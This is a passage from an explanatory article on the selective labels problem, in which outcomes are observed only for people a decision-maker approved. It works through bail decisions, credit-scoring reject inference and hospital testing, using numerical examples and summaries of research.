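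These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. These include recruitment, according to the law firm Cobalt's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The original date was 2 August 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force only days before that, on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). A hiring system already on the market before December 2027 will come under the rules only if its design is significantly changed after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

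## Bail decisions: outcomes known only for those released

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, judges must base this decision on what the defendant would do if released. In New York they consider only whether the defendant would miss a court date, while in most other places they also consider the risk of a new crime. Court records eventually show what released defendants did, but nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released, just as a company never learns how the applicants it turned away would have done in an interview.

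Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It also arises when lenders refuse borrowers and when hospitals leave patients untested.

Suppose X is what the court's file records about a defendant, Y is the outcome (1 if the defendant would fail to appear after release) and D is the judge's decision (1 for release). A judge who consults a model wants to know Pr(Y=1 | X). Data on released defendants give only Pr(Y=1 | X, D=1), the risk among people whom an earlier judge thought safe enough to release.

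### Five ways to label a jailed defendant

Unlike an unmarked résumé, a jailed defendant's file has a label. It lists the defendant as having appeared in court, because guards bring jailed defendants there. Steging and Zbiegień (2026) studied 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020 in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*. Only 0.01% of the defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, usually because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. A developer who uses such files unchanged therefore trains the model to treat defendants who were denied bail as the most reliable.

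Steging and Zbiegień compared this with four other ways to handle jailed defendants in the training data. The developer can count them all as failures, which is the negativity assumption again. The developer can also drop them, drop them and give extra weight to released defendants who resemble them, or give each one the usual outcome of the most similar released defendants.

Suppose 200 defendants have identical records. Judges release 120 of them, of whom 24 fail to appear, and jail the other 80.

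| Treatment of the 80 jailed defendants | Failure rate the model learns |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome (appeared) | 12% |
| Count them as failures | 52% |
| Drop them | 20% |
| Drop them and reweight the released | 20% |
| Estimate from similar released defendants | 20% |

In the Pennsylvania study, the method of handling jailed defendants in the data affected the predictions more than the choice among three types of model. Once the jailed defendants were dropped, reweighting the released ones barely changed the predictions. Judging from the table, this may be because reweighting changes nothing among people with the same record, so it matters only when a model is too simple to fit each kind of record separately.

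Testing the models on defendants with known outcomes did little to show which treatment was best. Every combination of model and treatment scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. These are weak models, and their similar scores can't be used to judge how they would do on the people in jail.

Counting jailed defendants as failures is especially harsh on the poor, because it records people who could not afford bail as having missed court. Many of the jailed defendants in the Pennsylvania file had bail set by a judge but paid only part of it or none. Steging and Zbiegień note that about a third of people awaiting trial in American jails cannot pay their bail.

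### What judges notice and the file omits

Dropping the jailed defendants avoids inventing outcomes, but it misleads when judges act on relevant facts that the file omits, as in the example of bias reversal in hiring.

Suppose that 100 of the 200 defendants come to the hearing with a relative who promises to get them to court, and that nobody records this. If released, 10 of these 100 would fail to appear, compared with 50 of the 100 who come alone. The judge can see who has come with a relative, and releases 90 of those defendants and 30 of those who came alone.

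| | With a relative | Alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Released | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Released and failed to appear | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Jailed | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Jailed, would have failed to appear | 1 | 35 | 36 |

A model trained on the released defendants learns a failure rate of 20%. The true rate for people with this record is 60 in 200, or 30%, and for those in jail it is 45%.

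As with the applicants marked by the same reviewers, testing the model on newly released defendants would not reveal the error, because they would also fail 20% of the time. If the court then released everyone with this record because the model rated them low-risk, it would expect 40 failures and get 60.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to test an algorithm against judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. The method, called contraction, starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and uses the algorithm only to choose which of them to jail. The researcher knows how all of these defendants behaved and can take the ones the algorithm would jail out of the count. The method never releases anyone the judge jailed, because that person's outcome is unknown.

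The researcher finds the most lenient judge and takes all of that judge's cases. Suppose the judge had 100 cases and released 90 people, 18 of whom failed to appear. The algorithm ranks these 90 by predicted risk. To compare the algorithm with a stricter judge who releases 70 of 100, the researcher moves the 20 riskiest people from "released" to "jailed" and counts the failures among the 70 still released. If 10 of the 20 had failed to appear, 8 failures are left.

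| | Lenient judge | Lenient judge, then algorithm | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Failed to appear | 18 | 8 | 12 |

In this example, the algorithm does better than the stricter judge, with 8 failures instead of 12 at the same release rate. All 8 failures actually happened and are recorded in the court's file.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges hear similar defendants, so the method needs courts that assign cases more or less at random. It also needs judges who differ in leniency. If every judge released 70 in 100, there would be nothing to contract. Even in this example, the method cannot test a policy of releasing 95 in 100. The method also needs many cases. With 100 per judge, the difference of 4 failures has a standard error of about 4.2, so it could easily be luck. With 2,500 per judge and the same rates, the difference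 would be 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.85 points.

Another limit of contraction is that it tests the algorithm on top of the lenient judge's decisions, since the 10 people whom that judge jailed stay in jail throughout. If the judge had noticed something alarming about them that the file omits, the algorithm would get credit for keeping them in jail, even though it might have released some of them if used alone. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic for comparing algorithms with judges, and summarises the 2017 finding as showing that algorithms can do better than some judges.

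### Strict and lenient judges in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), the same five researchers, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, applied the idea to the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working in the courtroom at the time. Among cases from the same courthouse, day of the week and year, they found no link between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics.

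"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" describes a model trained on released defendants to predict failures to appear. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear. The judges may have been willing to accept high risks, so these figures alone do not prove them wrong. But if a judge who ranked defendants correctly became stricter, they would first jail the riskiest of those they now release.

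Stricter judges jailed additional defendants whom the model rated as lower risk, while still releasing some it rated as high risk. Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed more defendants than the most lenient group did. All of these extra detentions could have come from the 12% of defendants the model rated riskiest, but only about a third did.

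Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of all defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with only an extra 6.3% jailed. Jailing the full extra 13.0% in that order would have reduced failures by 32.9%. These figures, like those from contraction, require no guesses about how people in jail would have behaved. The results might have arisen because the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting the worst risks, but Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence against this.

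The researchers' most quoted figures do require guesses. They estimate that if the model had made every decision, New York could have had about 25% fewer failures to appear with the same number of people in jail, or about 42% fewer people in jail with the same number of failures to appear. The model would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. That assumption fails in the example of the relatives. To check it, the researchers simulated worse behaviour. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, explains that they did this for the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The results stayed broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions.

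They also found signs that New York's judges gained little from information missing from the file. They trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, then simulated releasing the defendants it rated most likely to be released first. The model used only the file, yet the simulated decisions were much better than the judges' own. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, perhaps a mood or a defendant's appearance, seems to have made their decisions worse on average. If so, leaving jailed defendants out of the data does less damage in New York than it would in a court where unrecorded facts improved judges' decisions.

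All these gains depend on courts acting on the predictions. Steging and Zbiegień cite a large randomised trial in which giving judges scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool, had little effect on whom they jailed.

### Estimating the behaviour of people never released

Contraction does not account for the jailed defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the same differences between judges to estimate how those defendants would have behaved on average. Their paper *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021) found that two models trained on New York bail data, one sophisticated and one simple, discriminated against Black defendants even though neither used race. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), a later paper by the three economists, measures the discrimination input by input and removes it.

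The researchers start by imagining a judge who releases nearly everyone. If she hears a random share of the cases, the misconduct rate among the people she releases is close to the rate among all defendants. No such judge exists, but some New York judges released 85% of defendants or more. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, fit a curve, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

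For example, suppose judges who release 60%, 70% and 80% of defendants see misconduct rates of 24%, 27% and 30% among those they release. A straight line through these points reaches 36% at full release. Out of every 100 defendants, a judge who releases 80 sees 24 misbehave, but 36 would misbehave if all 100 were released. The other 12 must be among the 20 in jail, so 60% of those jailed would misbehave if released.

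The estimate depends on extending the trend line beyond the data. If the few defendants whom every judge jails are far more dangerous than the trend implies, the estimate will be too low. The method also assumes that a judge affects misconduct only by deciding whom to release.

The same procedure estimates how misconduct is related to race and to each item in the file, which is all that Arnold and colleagues need to measure discrimination. They define it as a gap in average risk scores between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. In symbols,

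score = α + Δ·G + φ·Y* + error,

where G is 1 for a Black defendant and Y* is 1 for someone who would commit misconduct if released, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Δ is the discrimination. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, as most bail tools do, it can be split into parts:

Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …

Here β is the model's weight on an input, and Γ is how much higher that input is, on average, for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same Y*. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way, perhaps because police and prosecutors treated them more harshly in the past. If a conviction adds 0.10 to the score, this input adds 0.01 to the gap.

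The researchers first built a standard model using data only from released defendants, with 12 inputs such as past convictions and details of the charge. It scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and nearly every input contributed to this gap.

They then used the extrapolated figures to fit the model to all defendants, not just those released. This reduced its mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the discrimination. Next, they subtracted Γ from each Black defendant's value for each input and fitted the model again. This removed the discrimination, and the error was still 12.1% below the standard model's, at about 0.21 compared with 0.24. Giving every defendant a score of 0.5 would produce an error of 0.25, so even the corrected model is only a rough guide to what any one person will do.

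Missing outcomes and racial discrimination were largely separate problems in New York. Adjusting the inputs worked about as well when Arnold and colleagues used only released defendants and did not correct for the selection. The gain in accuracy is also consistent with the finding that judges responded to noise, because a simple model fitted to released defendants will fit riskier people badly even if judges saw only what was in the file.

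The definition is flawed because a new arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, Y* itself is biased, and equalising scores among people with the same Y* preserves the bias. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police. The adjustment also uses the defendant's race explicitly, and the researchers say it is unclear whether American discrimination law allows this.

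### Cases on which every expert agrees

These methods rely on disagreement between judges, so they are least informative in cases where judges agree. In New Hampshire, for instance, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Reweighting does not help in such cases either, because there are no released defendants to weight more heavily.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using agreement among experts to fill in missing labels. They train a model to predict the experts' decision from the case file. If the model gives a case less than, say, a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal its outcome, they add the case to the training data with the experts' view as its label. For bail, defendants whom practically every judge would jail are labelled as failures to appear, while defendants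 on whom judges differ are left out unless a judge released them. This confines the negativity assumption to the cases where it seems safest.

The researchers tried the method on data from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The data covered 47,305 children, and the outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years of the call. That outcome was known only for investigated calls. The added labels did not change the overall accuracy the researchers could measure, probably because there were few calls that staff agreed almost unanimously to reject.

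The method did help in a second test with partly artificial data. The researchers relabelled every call with a 90% or lower chance of investigation as both rejected and harmless, which made the experts' rejections correct by construction. The test therefore shows that a model can absorb expert knowledge, but it provides no evidence that the real experts' rejections were correct.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. Suppose judges jail 980 of 1,000 defendants who have no fixed address, and only 4 of the 20 they release fail to appear. The observed failure rate is 20%, but labelling the 980 as failures would teach the model a rate above 95%. If courts then followed the model, evidence against the shared belief would become even rarer. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave the problem of shared misconceptions to future work. They suggest that when it is unclear why experts agree, developers should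 use the method only to look for cases where a model trained on known outcomes contradicts a near-unanimous decision.

Judges may also agree for reasons unrelated to the outcome being predicted. In New Hampshire, for example, they jail murder suspects because of the charge, whether or not the suspect would have returned to court. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that a model trained on labels based on this agreement predicts a mixture of the outcome and whatever else the experts considered.

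### What can be bounded

We can bound the misconduct rate for all defendants without assuming anything about how judges choose, because each jailed defendant either would or would not have committed misconduct if released. Arnold and colleagues report that New York judges released 72% of defendants and that 30% of those released committed misconduct. The rate if everyone were released would therefore be between 21.6%, if none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, and 49.6%, if all of them would have. The range is 20.5% to 44.5% for white defendants and 23.5% to 54.5% for Black defendants. These ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from these counts alone which group's rate is higher.

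Steging and Zbiegień suggest using two of their treatments as bounds, with the recorded appearances as the lower bound and detention counted as failure as the upper. In the table of 200 defendants, these are 12% and 52%. The bounds apply to rates like these but not to the scores of the Pennsylvania models, which are not rates because the researchers balanced the training data so that half the cases were failures.

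If we assume that jailed defendants are at least as likely to misbehave as released ones, but at most twice as likely, the range for New York's overall rate narrows to between 30% and 38.4%. Random assignment also narrows the range, to 15 points if a judge hears a random share of cases and releases 85% of the defendants.

A single figure requires a stronger assumption. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate a model's average error from selectively labelled data, even for a new population with a different mix of people. Within one population, the calculation averages

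(D / π(X)) × L

over all cases, where L is the model's error on a case and π(X) is the probability of release for someone with that record. Li and colleagues reweighted their hiring records in much the same way.

The result is correct only if release depends on no relevant information outside the file and every defendant has some chance of release. Ulichney and Coston note that the data can partly test the second condition but cannot directly test the first. Where judges notice relatives in the courtroom, a model that predicted "will appear" for all 200 defendants would be wrong for 30% of them, but this method would give an error rate of 20%.

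Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask what a regulator could establish without that condition. They treat jailing someone who would have appeared in court as just as bad an error as releasing someone who would not have, and measure unfairness by the difference between two groups' detention rates. An algorithm is efficient if no other algorithm can reduce either group's errors or the unfairness without increasing another of these three quantities.

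A simplified example shows how it is sometimes possible to decide whether to release or jail defendants despite the missing outcomes. Judges release 90 of 100 defendants with one kind of record, and 9 of those released fail to appear. Even if the 10 in jail would all have failed to appear, an algorithm that releases everyone with this record makes at most 19 errors, while one that jails them all makes at least 81. Of 100 defendants with another kind of record, judges release 40, and 10 of those fail to appear. Releasing all 100 could produce anywhere from 10 to 70 errors, so the data are not enough to decide whether to release or jail them.

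Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole algorithms. If no possible set of missing outcomes would make a court's algorithm efficient, they can construct a single alternative that makes fewer errors for both groups without increasing unfairness, whatever the jailed defendants would have done. An algorithm that passes this test may still be bad, because it needs to be efficient under only one possible set of missing outcomes. Their October 2026 draft proves the result but does not yet apply it to real cases.

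## Consumer loans: refused applicants counted as defaulters

A lender finds out whether applicants will repay only if it lends to them. In 2012 the American online lender LendingClub refused 337,277 of 390,644 applications, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026). Of the 53,367 loans it made, 8,644 (16%) defaulted. The default rate for all applications could have been anywhere from 2%, if all the refused applicants would have repaid, to 89%, if they would all have defaulted.

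Lenders rate applicants with a scorecard, a model that estimates a person's chance of defaulting. Reject inference is the credit industry's name for assigning labels to refused applicants so that they can be included in the training data. *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques*, a presentation for the credit bureau Experian (Gregory and Etimova, 2013), describes leaving these applicants out as easy and quick, but biased by the lender's earlier decisions.

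### Labelling 100 refused applicants

The crudest form of reject inference marks every refused applicant as bad, which is the negativity assumption. Another, the hard cutoff, uses a scorecard trained on approved borrowers to estimate each refused applicant's risk, then marks those above a chosen level as bad and the rest as good. A third, parcelling, groups refused applicants into bands by estimated risk and marks some in each band as bad at random. The analyst usually sets the share marked bad higher than the default rate among approved borrowers in the same band, on the grounds that the lender had reasons to refuse these applicants.

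Suppose 200 people apply for loans and a lender refuses 100 of them, but 60 of those refused would have repaid. The only feature in the data is whether an applicant has a higher or lower income.

| | Higher income | Lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 60 | 40 |
| Approved and defaulted | 12 | 16 |
| Refused | 40 | 60 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 10 | 30 |

The next scorecard depends on how the lender labels the 100 refusals.

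| Treatment of the refused | Estimated risk, higher income | Estimated risk, lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20% | 40% |
| Mark all as bad | 52% | 76% |
| Hard cutoff at 30% | 12% | 76% |
| Parcelling, refused 1.25 times as risky | 22% | 46% |
| Parcelling, refused twice as risky | 28% | 64% |
| True risk | 22% | 46% |

If the lender approves anyone with an estimated risk below 30%, marking all refused applicants as bad makes it turn down all 200 applicants. A lender would notice that and raise its cutoff, so the order of the scores matters more than their level. When every refusal counts as bad, differences in approval rates can distort that order, much as uneven labelling rates do. A group's estimated chance of repaying is its approval rate multiplied by the share of its approved borrowers who repay. This is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the higher-income applicants and 0.4 × 0.6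 = 0.24 for the lower-income ones. If the lender approved only 20% of a third group, perhaps recent immigrants, and 90% of those repaid, the group would score 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and rank last, despite having the best repayment record of the three.

### Why inferred labels may add nothing

Hand and Henley (1993) made the classic objection to the practice in *Can reject inference ever work?*, arguing that labels inferred from approved borrowers add no information about refused applicants unless the lender makes further assumptions.

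A variant called fuzzy augmentation shows this clearly. The lender fits a logistic regression to approved borrowers, uses it to estimate each refused applicant's default risk, and adds the refused applicants to the data with those estimates as fractional labels. The 40 higher-income refusals then count as 8 defaults and 32 repayments. With the 12 real defaults, there are now 20 defaults among 100 applicants, the same 20% rate as before. Refitting returns the original model because every new label equals that model's prediction.

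A hard cutoff changes the model only by rounding its predictions to 1 or 0, while parcelling changes it through the multiplier. In the example, a multiplier of 1.25 is right and 2 is far too high, but the lender's records fit both equally well.

Tom (2023), in *Reject Inference Fallacies*, agrees that inference from a model built on approved borrowers "provides no new information", but argues that such a model already extrapolates quite well to refused applicants. How well it extrapolates depends partly on what the lender knew. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, note that many researchers trace the problem to a missing variable, as with the relatives in the courtroom. For example, staff may refuse someone because of a court judgment that the scorecard leaves out.

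*AI-BAAM* (2025) applied a scorecard built on approved small businesses in Malaysia to 264 refused ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them high-risk and none low-risk, and the paper concluded that the refusals were "grounded in genuine credit risk indicators". These ratings are extrapolation rather than evidence, because nobody saw whether any of the 264 would have repaid and the scorecard had never been tested on businesses like them.

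To estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, some lenders check with a credit bureau how they repaid loans from other companies, although this covers only people another company approved. Statisticians also look for a "shadow variable", a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part of its own in the approval decision. Suppose that, among approved borrowers, 50% of those who repay and 10% of those who default have such a characteristic. If 34 of 100 refused applicants have it, then 60 of the 100 would have repaid, since 0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 34.

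Such a characteristic is hard to find. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examined all 13 characteristics in a German bank's records of 9,780 applications and found none suitable. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, had used the number of months at the current address because it was almost unrelated to approval, but it was almost unrelated to repayment too. The credit bureau score was the best predictor of repayment, but the bank had used it to decide which loans to approve. In LendingClub's 2014 records, the credit score was about five times as strongly related to approval as to repayment. Bücker argues that this was bound to happen, because a lender bases its approvals on whatever predicts repayment.

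### A test on borrowers approved at random

Practitioners still disagree about whether reject inference helps. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some attribute any benefit to chance, while others expect moderate gains. Most studies cannot resolve the disagreement because they test their methods on approved borrowers.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses better data. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, to get a sample of everyone who applied. Three of the five researchers worked at Monedo at the time. The researchers counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind. Of the unscored loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved after scoring. Monedo normally approved 20 to 40% of applicants, so if the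 two sets of loans are otherwise comparable, between 73% and 84% of loans to the applicants it refused would have gone bad.

Marking every refused applicant as bad would therefore have been correct for most of them, but it produced the worst of the ten scorecards the researchers tested on the random sample. The table shows five of the ten. A higher AUC means a better ranking by risk. The last column is an average over approval rates from 20 to 40%.

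| Treatment of the refused | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Mark all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Label only selected applicants | 0.817 | 22.1% |

One likely reason for the poor result is the number of refusals. The file held 18,047 refused applicants and about 15,400 approved borrowers who had gone bad, so refusals made up more than half of the bad labels. A scorecard trained on these labels largely learns to identify the applicants Monedo used to refuse.

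The researchers developed the method in the last row. It discards the refused applicants who are least like approved borrowers, because the model's guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are most like approved borrowers, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression then labels only the applicants it is most confident about, and marks more of them bad than good. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving. In a simulation, the best versions labelled fewer than one refused applicant in ten. Labelling all of them made the training data more representative but added many wrong labels.

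The improvement was small, adding at most about two cents of profit per dollar lent by Kozodoi and colleagues' estimate. They found a larger improvement from better testing. When they tested a scorecard on approved borrowers only, the estimated AUC was off by about 0.12. Adding refused applicants to the test reduced the error to about 0.01. They randomly labelled each refused applicant good or bad according to the risk an existing scorecard had given, and averaged the results over many draws. Hand and Henley's objection still applies, because this method assumes that the existing scores are roughly right for refused applicants. That was plausible at Monedo, where approval was fully automated and staff had little chance to act on facts missing from the file.

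By a rough estimate, the random approvals cost Monedo $117,000, assuming it recovered half of what each defaulter owed. Of the 1,967 loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% among people it would normally approve, a difference of about 530 bad loans. Each of those cost about $220, based on the average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest that the researchers assumed in their profit estimates. The randomly approved loans showed which methods worked, but were not used to train the improved scorecard.

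### Retraining on the loans a scorecard approved

Lenders update their scorecards as new loans come due, and each scorecard determines which outcomes will be available to train the next. In the example of 200 applicants, the hard cutoff gave estimated risks of 12% for higher incomes and 76% for lower incomes. Suppose the lender now approves everyone with an estimated risk below 30%, and another 200 similar people apply. It approves all 100 with higher incomes, 22 of them default, and the new data correct the estimate for that group from 12% to 22%.

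The lender refuses all 100 applicants with lower incomes because the current scorecard puts their risk above the cutoff, and it marks them all as bad. A scorecard trained on this second batch therefore estimates their risk at 100%, although their true risk is still 46%. Even if the lender later decided to accept a risk of 50%, it would go on refusing them. Retraining corrects a scorecard that is too optimistic about a group, because the lender sees the loans go bad, but it doesn't correct one that is too pessimistic, because the lender makes no loans that could reveal the error.

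The error does not always grow. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) found that accuracy deteriorates only slightly as lenders retrain. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of lending in which the lender left refused applicants out of the data instead of labelling them. The scorecard slowly improved as loans accumulated, but it never became as good as one trained on every applicant's outcome. On average, the share of bad loans among the people it approved was 6 percentage points higher. The lender would not have known, because a test on past approved borrowers predicted that about 1% of new loans would go bad, and about 21% did.

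### A lender that sees only successes

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example of how retraining can go wrong. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the behaviour of the people they score, but in this example nobody's behaviour changes.

Every applicant would repay. Each has a single feature x, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. The model estimates the chance of repayment as

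σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)),

where training can set θ anywhere from 0 to some limit B. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is at least 0.5.

If the lender could see everyone's outcome, training would minimise the average error

0.9 · log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this expression, σ(θ) − 0.1, is positive for every θ from 0 upwards, so the error is smallest at θ = 0. Everyone then gets an estimate of 0.5 and a loan.

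Suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. It refuses everyone with x = −1 and sees only the 10% with x = 1, all of whom repay. The average error on their records is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining pushes θ to B. If B is 5, the model gives the approved applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and the refused ones 0.7%. The lender refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, but its records contain only repaid loans.

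The result depends on how restricted the model is. With only one parameter, raising the estimated chance of repayment for people with x = 1 lowers it equally for people with x = −1. A model with a constant term could raise everyone's estimate at once. The example proves that retraining on approved cases can fail completely, but real scorecards are less restricted than this model.

Valdrighi and colleagues keep refused applicants in the data and train for the worst case within a range of plausible repayment rates. They base the range on similar approved applicants and a limit on how quickly the repayment rate can change from one kind of applicant to the next. If 70% of approved people with a certain credit score repay, and the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of score, then between 55% and 85% of people one unit lower repay. In a lending simulation based on American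 credit scores, this method came closer to a model trained on all outcomes than training on approved applicants did. Its main weakness is that a lender with a fixed cutoff cannot work out the limit from approved applicants alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small set of randomly approved applicants.

### Fairness measured among the approved

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warned in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that testing a model only on approved borrowers can be "highly misleading", particularly about fairness. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), who devised the example above, prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that such a test is useless for one common measure.

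The measure is equality of opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay, and the lender approves 90 of them in one group and 50 in the other. The true gap is 40 percentage points. If the lender looks only at approved borrowers, it counts 90 of 90 approved in the first group and 50 of 50 in the second. The measured gap is zero, as it would be under any policy, because everyone in the data was approved. Two other measures in the study can also show no gap among approved borrowers when there is one among all applicants.

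They then simulated a lender whose applicants' credit scores rise by a point after a repaid loan and fall by a point after a default. Three algorithms meant to limit the gap measured it only among approved borrowers, and left true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. An algorithm that optimized only for profit left a gap of 0.38.

The researchers' own algorithm estimates the missing outcomes and is penalised when the people it refuses differ too much from those it has approved before, so it approves some riskier applicants. It reduced the gap to 0.03, compared with 0.05 for an algorithm given every outcome. It was also less profitable. The simulated lender started with 1,000 units of money and held an average of 1,246 with this algorithm, compared with about 1,625 with the profit-seeking one. The theory behind the algorithm assumes that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, but a lender with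 a fixed cutoff gives some applicants no chance. A version that refused the least promising applicants outright kept the gap to 0.05 in the simulation.

### Approving a few people who would normally be refused

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) propose that lenders approve a small share of the applicants they would otherwise refuse. In experiments on three real datasets, approving 2 to 5% of these applicants was enough to show how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. Approving some of them improved the quality of the lender's refusals, but accuracy was highest when the lender approved none, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would drop the practice.

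A lender needs fewer loans to detect this labelling error than to correct it. A lender that refuses 10,000 people and approves a random 2% of them makes 200 extra loans. If 60% of refused applicants would repay, the repayment rate estimated from those loans has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is easily precise enough to rule out the assumption that every refused applicant would default, but 200 outcomes are far too few to train a scorecard like Monedo's, which used 2,409 features.

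The cost also depends on which refused applicants receive loans. Monedo's figures imply that between 146 and 168 of those 200 borrowers would fall at least three months behind, which would harm them as well as the lender. A lender could reduce the harm by choosing applicants who just missed the cutoff, but it would then learn little about those who scored lower.

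## Hospital patients: the untested counted as healthy, and cost counted as need

A hospital learns whether a patient has an infection only if a doctor orders a test. Missing results are another case of selective labels, like the outcomes of jailed defendants and refused borrowers, but they are easier to overlook. A list of positive test results leaves out both healthy and untested patients, so developers of clinical models commonly label both groups as free of the disease.

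Developers have practical reasons for counting untested patients as healthy. Reading every chart for a diagnosis costs too much when a database covers hundreds of thousands of admissions, so they take their labels from test results. Some medical definitions also require a test. Several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rely on a blood culture, so a patient who never had one cannot count as a case. Developers could train on tested patients only, but that model might not apply to anyone else. According to Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, this limitation is the usual justification for counting the untested as healthy.

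Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have identical records and the same rate of infection, but doctors test group A twice as often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Infected | 100 | 100 |
| Tested | 500 | 250 |
| Tested and infected | 80 | 40 |
| Untested and infected | 20 | 60 |
| Rate if the untested count as healthy | 8% | 4% |
| Rate among the tested only | 16% | 16% |
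| True rate | 10% | 10% |

Counting the untested as healthy makes group B's infection rate look half as high as group A's. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to test, doctors will test group B even less, and the next set of labels will miss even more of its infections. Training only on tested patients treats the groups alike but puts everyone's risk at 16%, because the doctors chose whom to test using signs that the file omits, just as the judges acted on seeing relatives in the courtroom.

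Unlike a stack of starred résumés, a hospital file shows who was tested. A negative result is therefore a real negative, and anyone can count how often doctors test each kind of patient. But this testing rate can differ from the labelling rate, which is the share of infected patients who are tested. Doctors tested 50% of group A and 25% of group B, but 80% of the infected patients in group A and 40% of those in group B. The two rates match only if infected patients are no more likely to get a test than healthy patients with the same record.

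### Unequal testing and undertesting

Chang and colleagues use the term "disparate censorship" for any difference between two groups in the overall share of patients who get a test:

P₀(t=1) ≠ P₁(t=1).

Undertesting is a difference between patients at equal risk. If r is a patient's probability of having the disease, group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 when

∫ max(0, P₀(t=1 | r) − P₁(t=1 | r)) dr > 0.

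This means that doctors test group 0 more often than group 1 within some range of risk. The formula ignores ranges where they test group 1 more often, so each group can be undertested relative to the other at different levels of risk.

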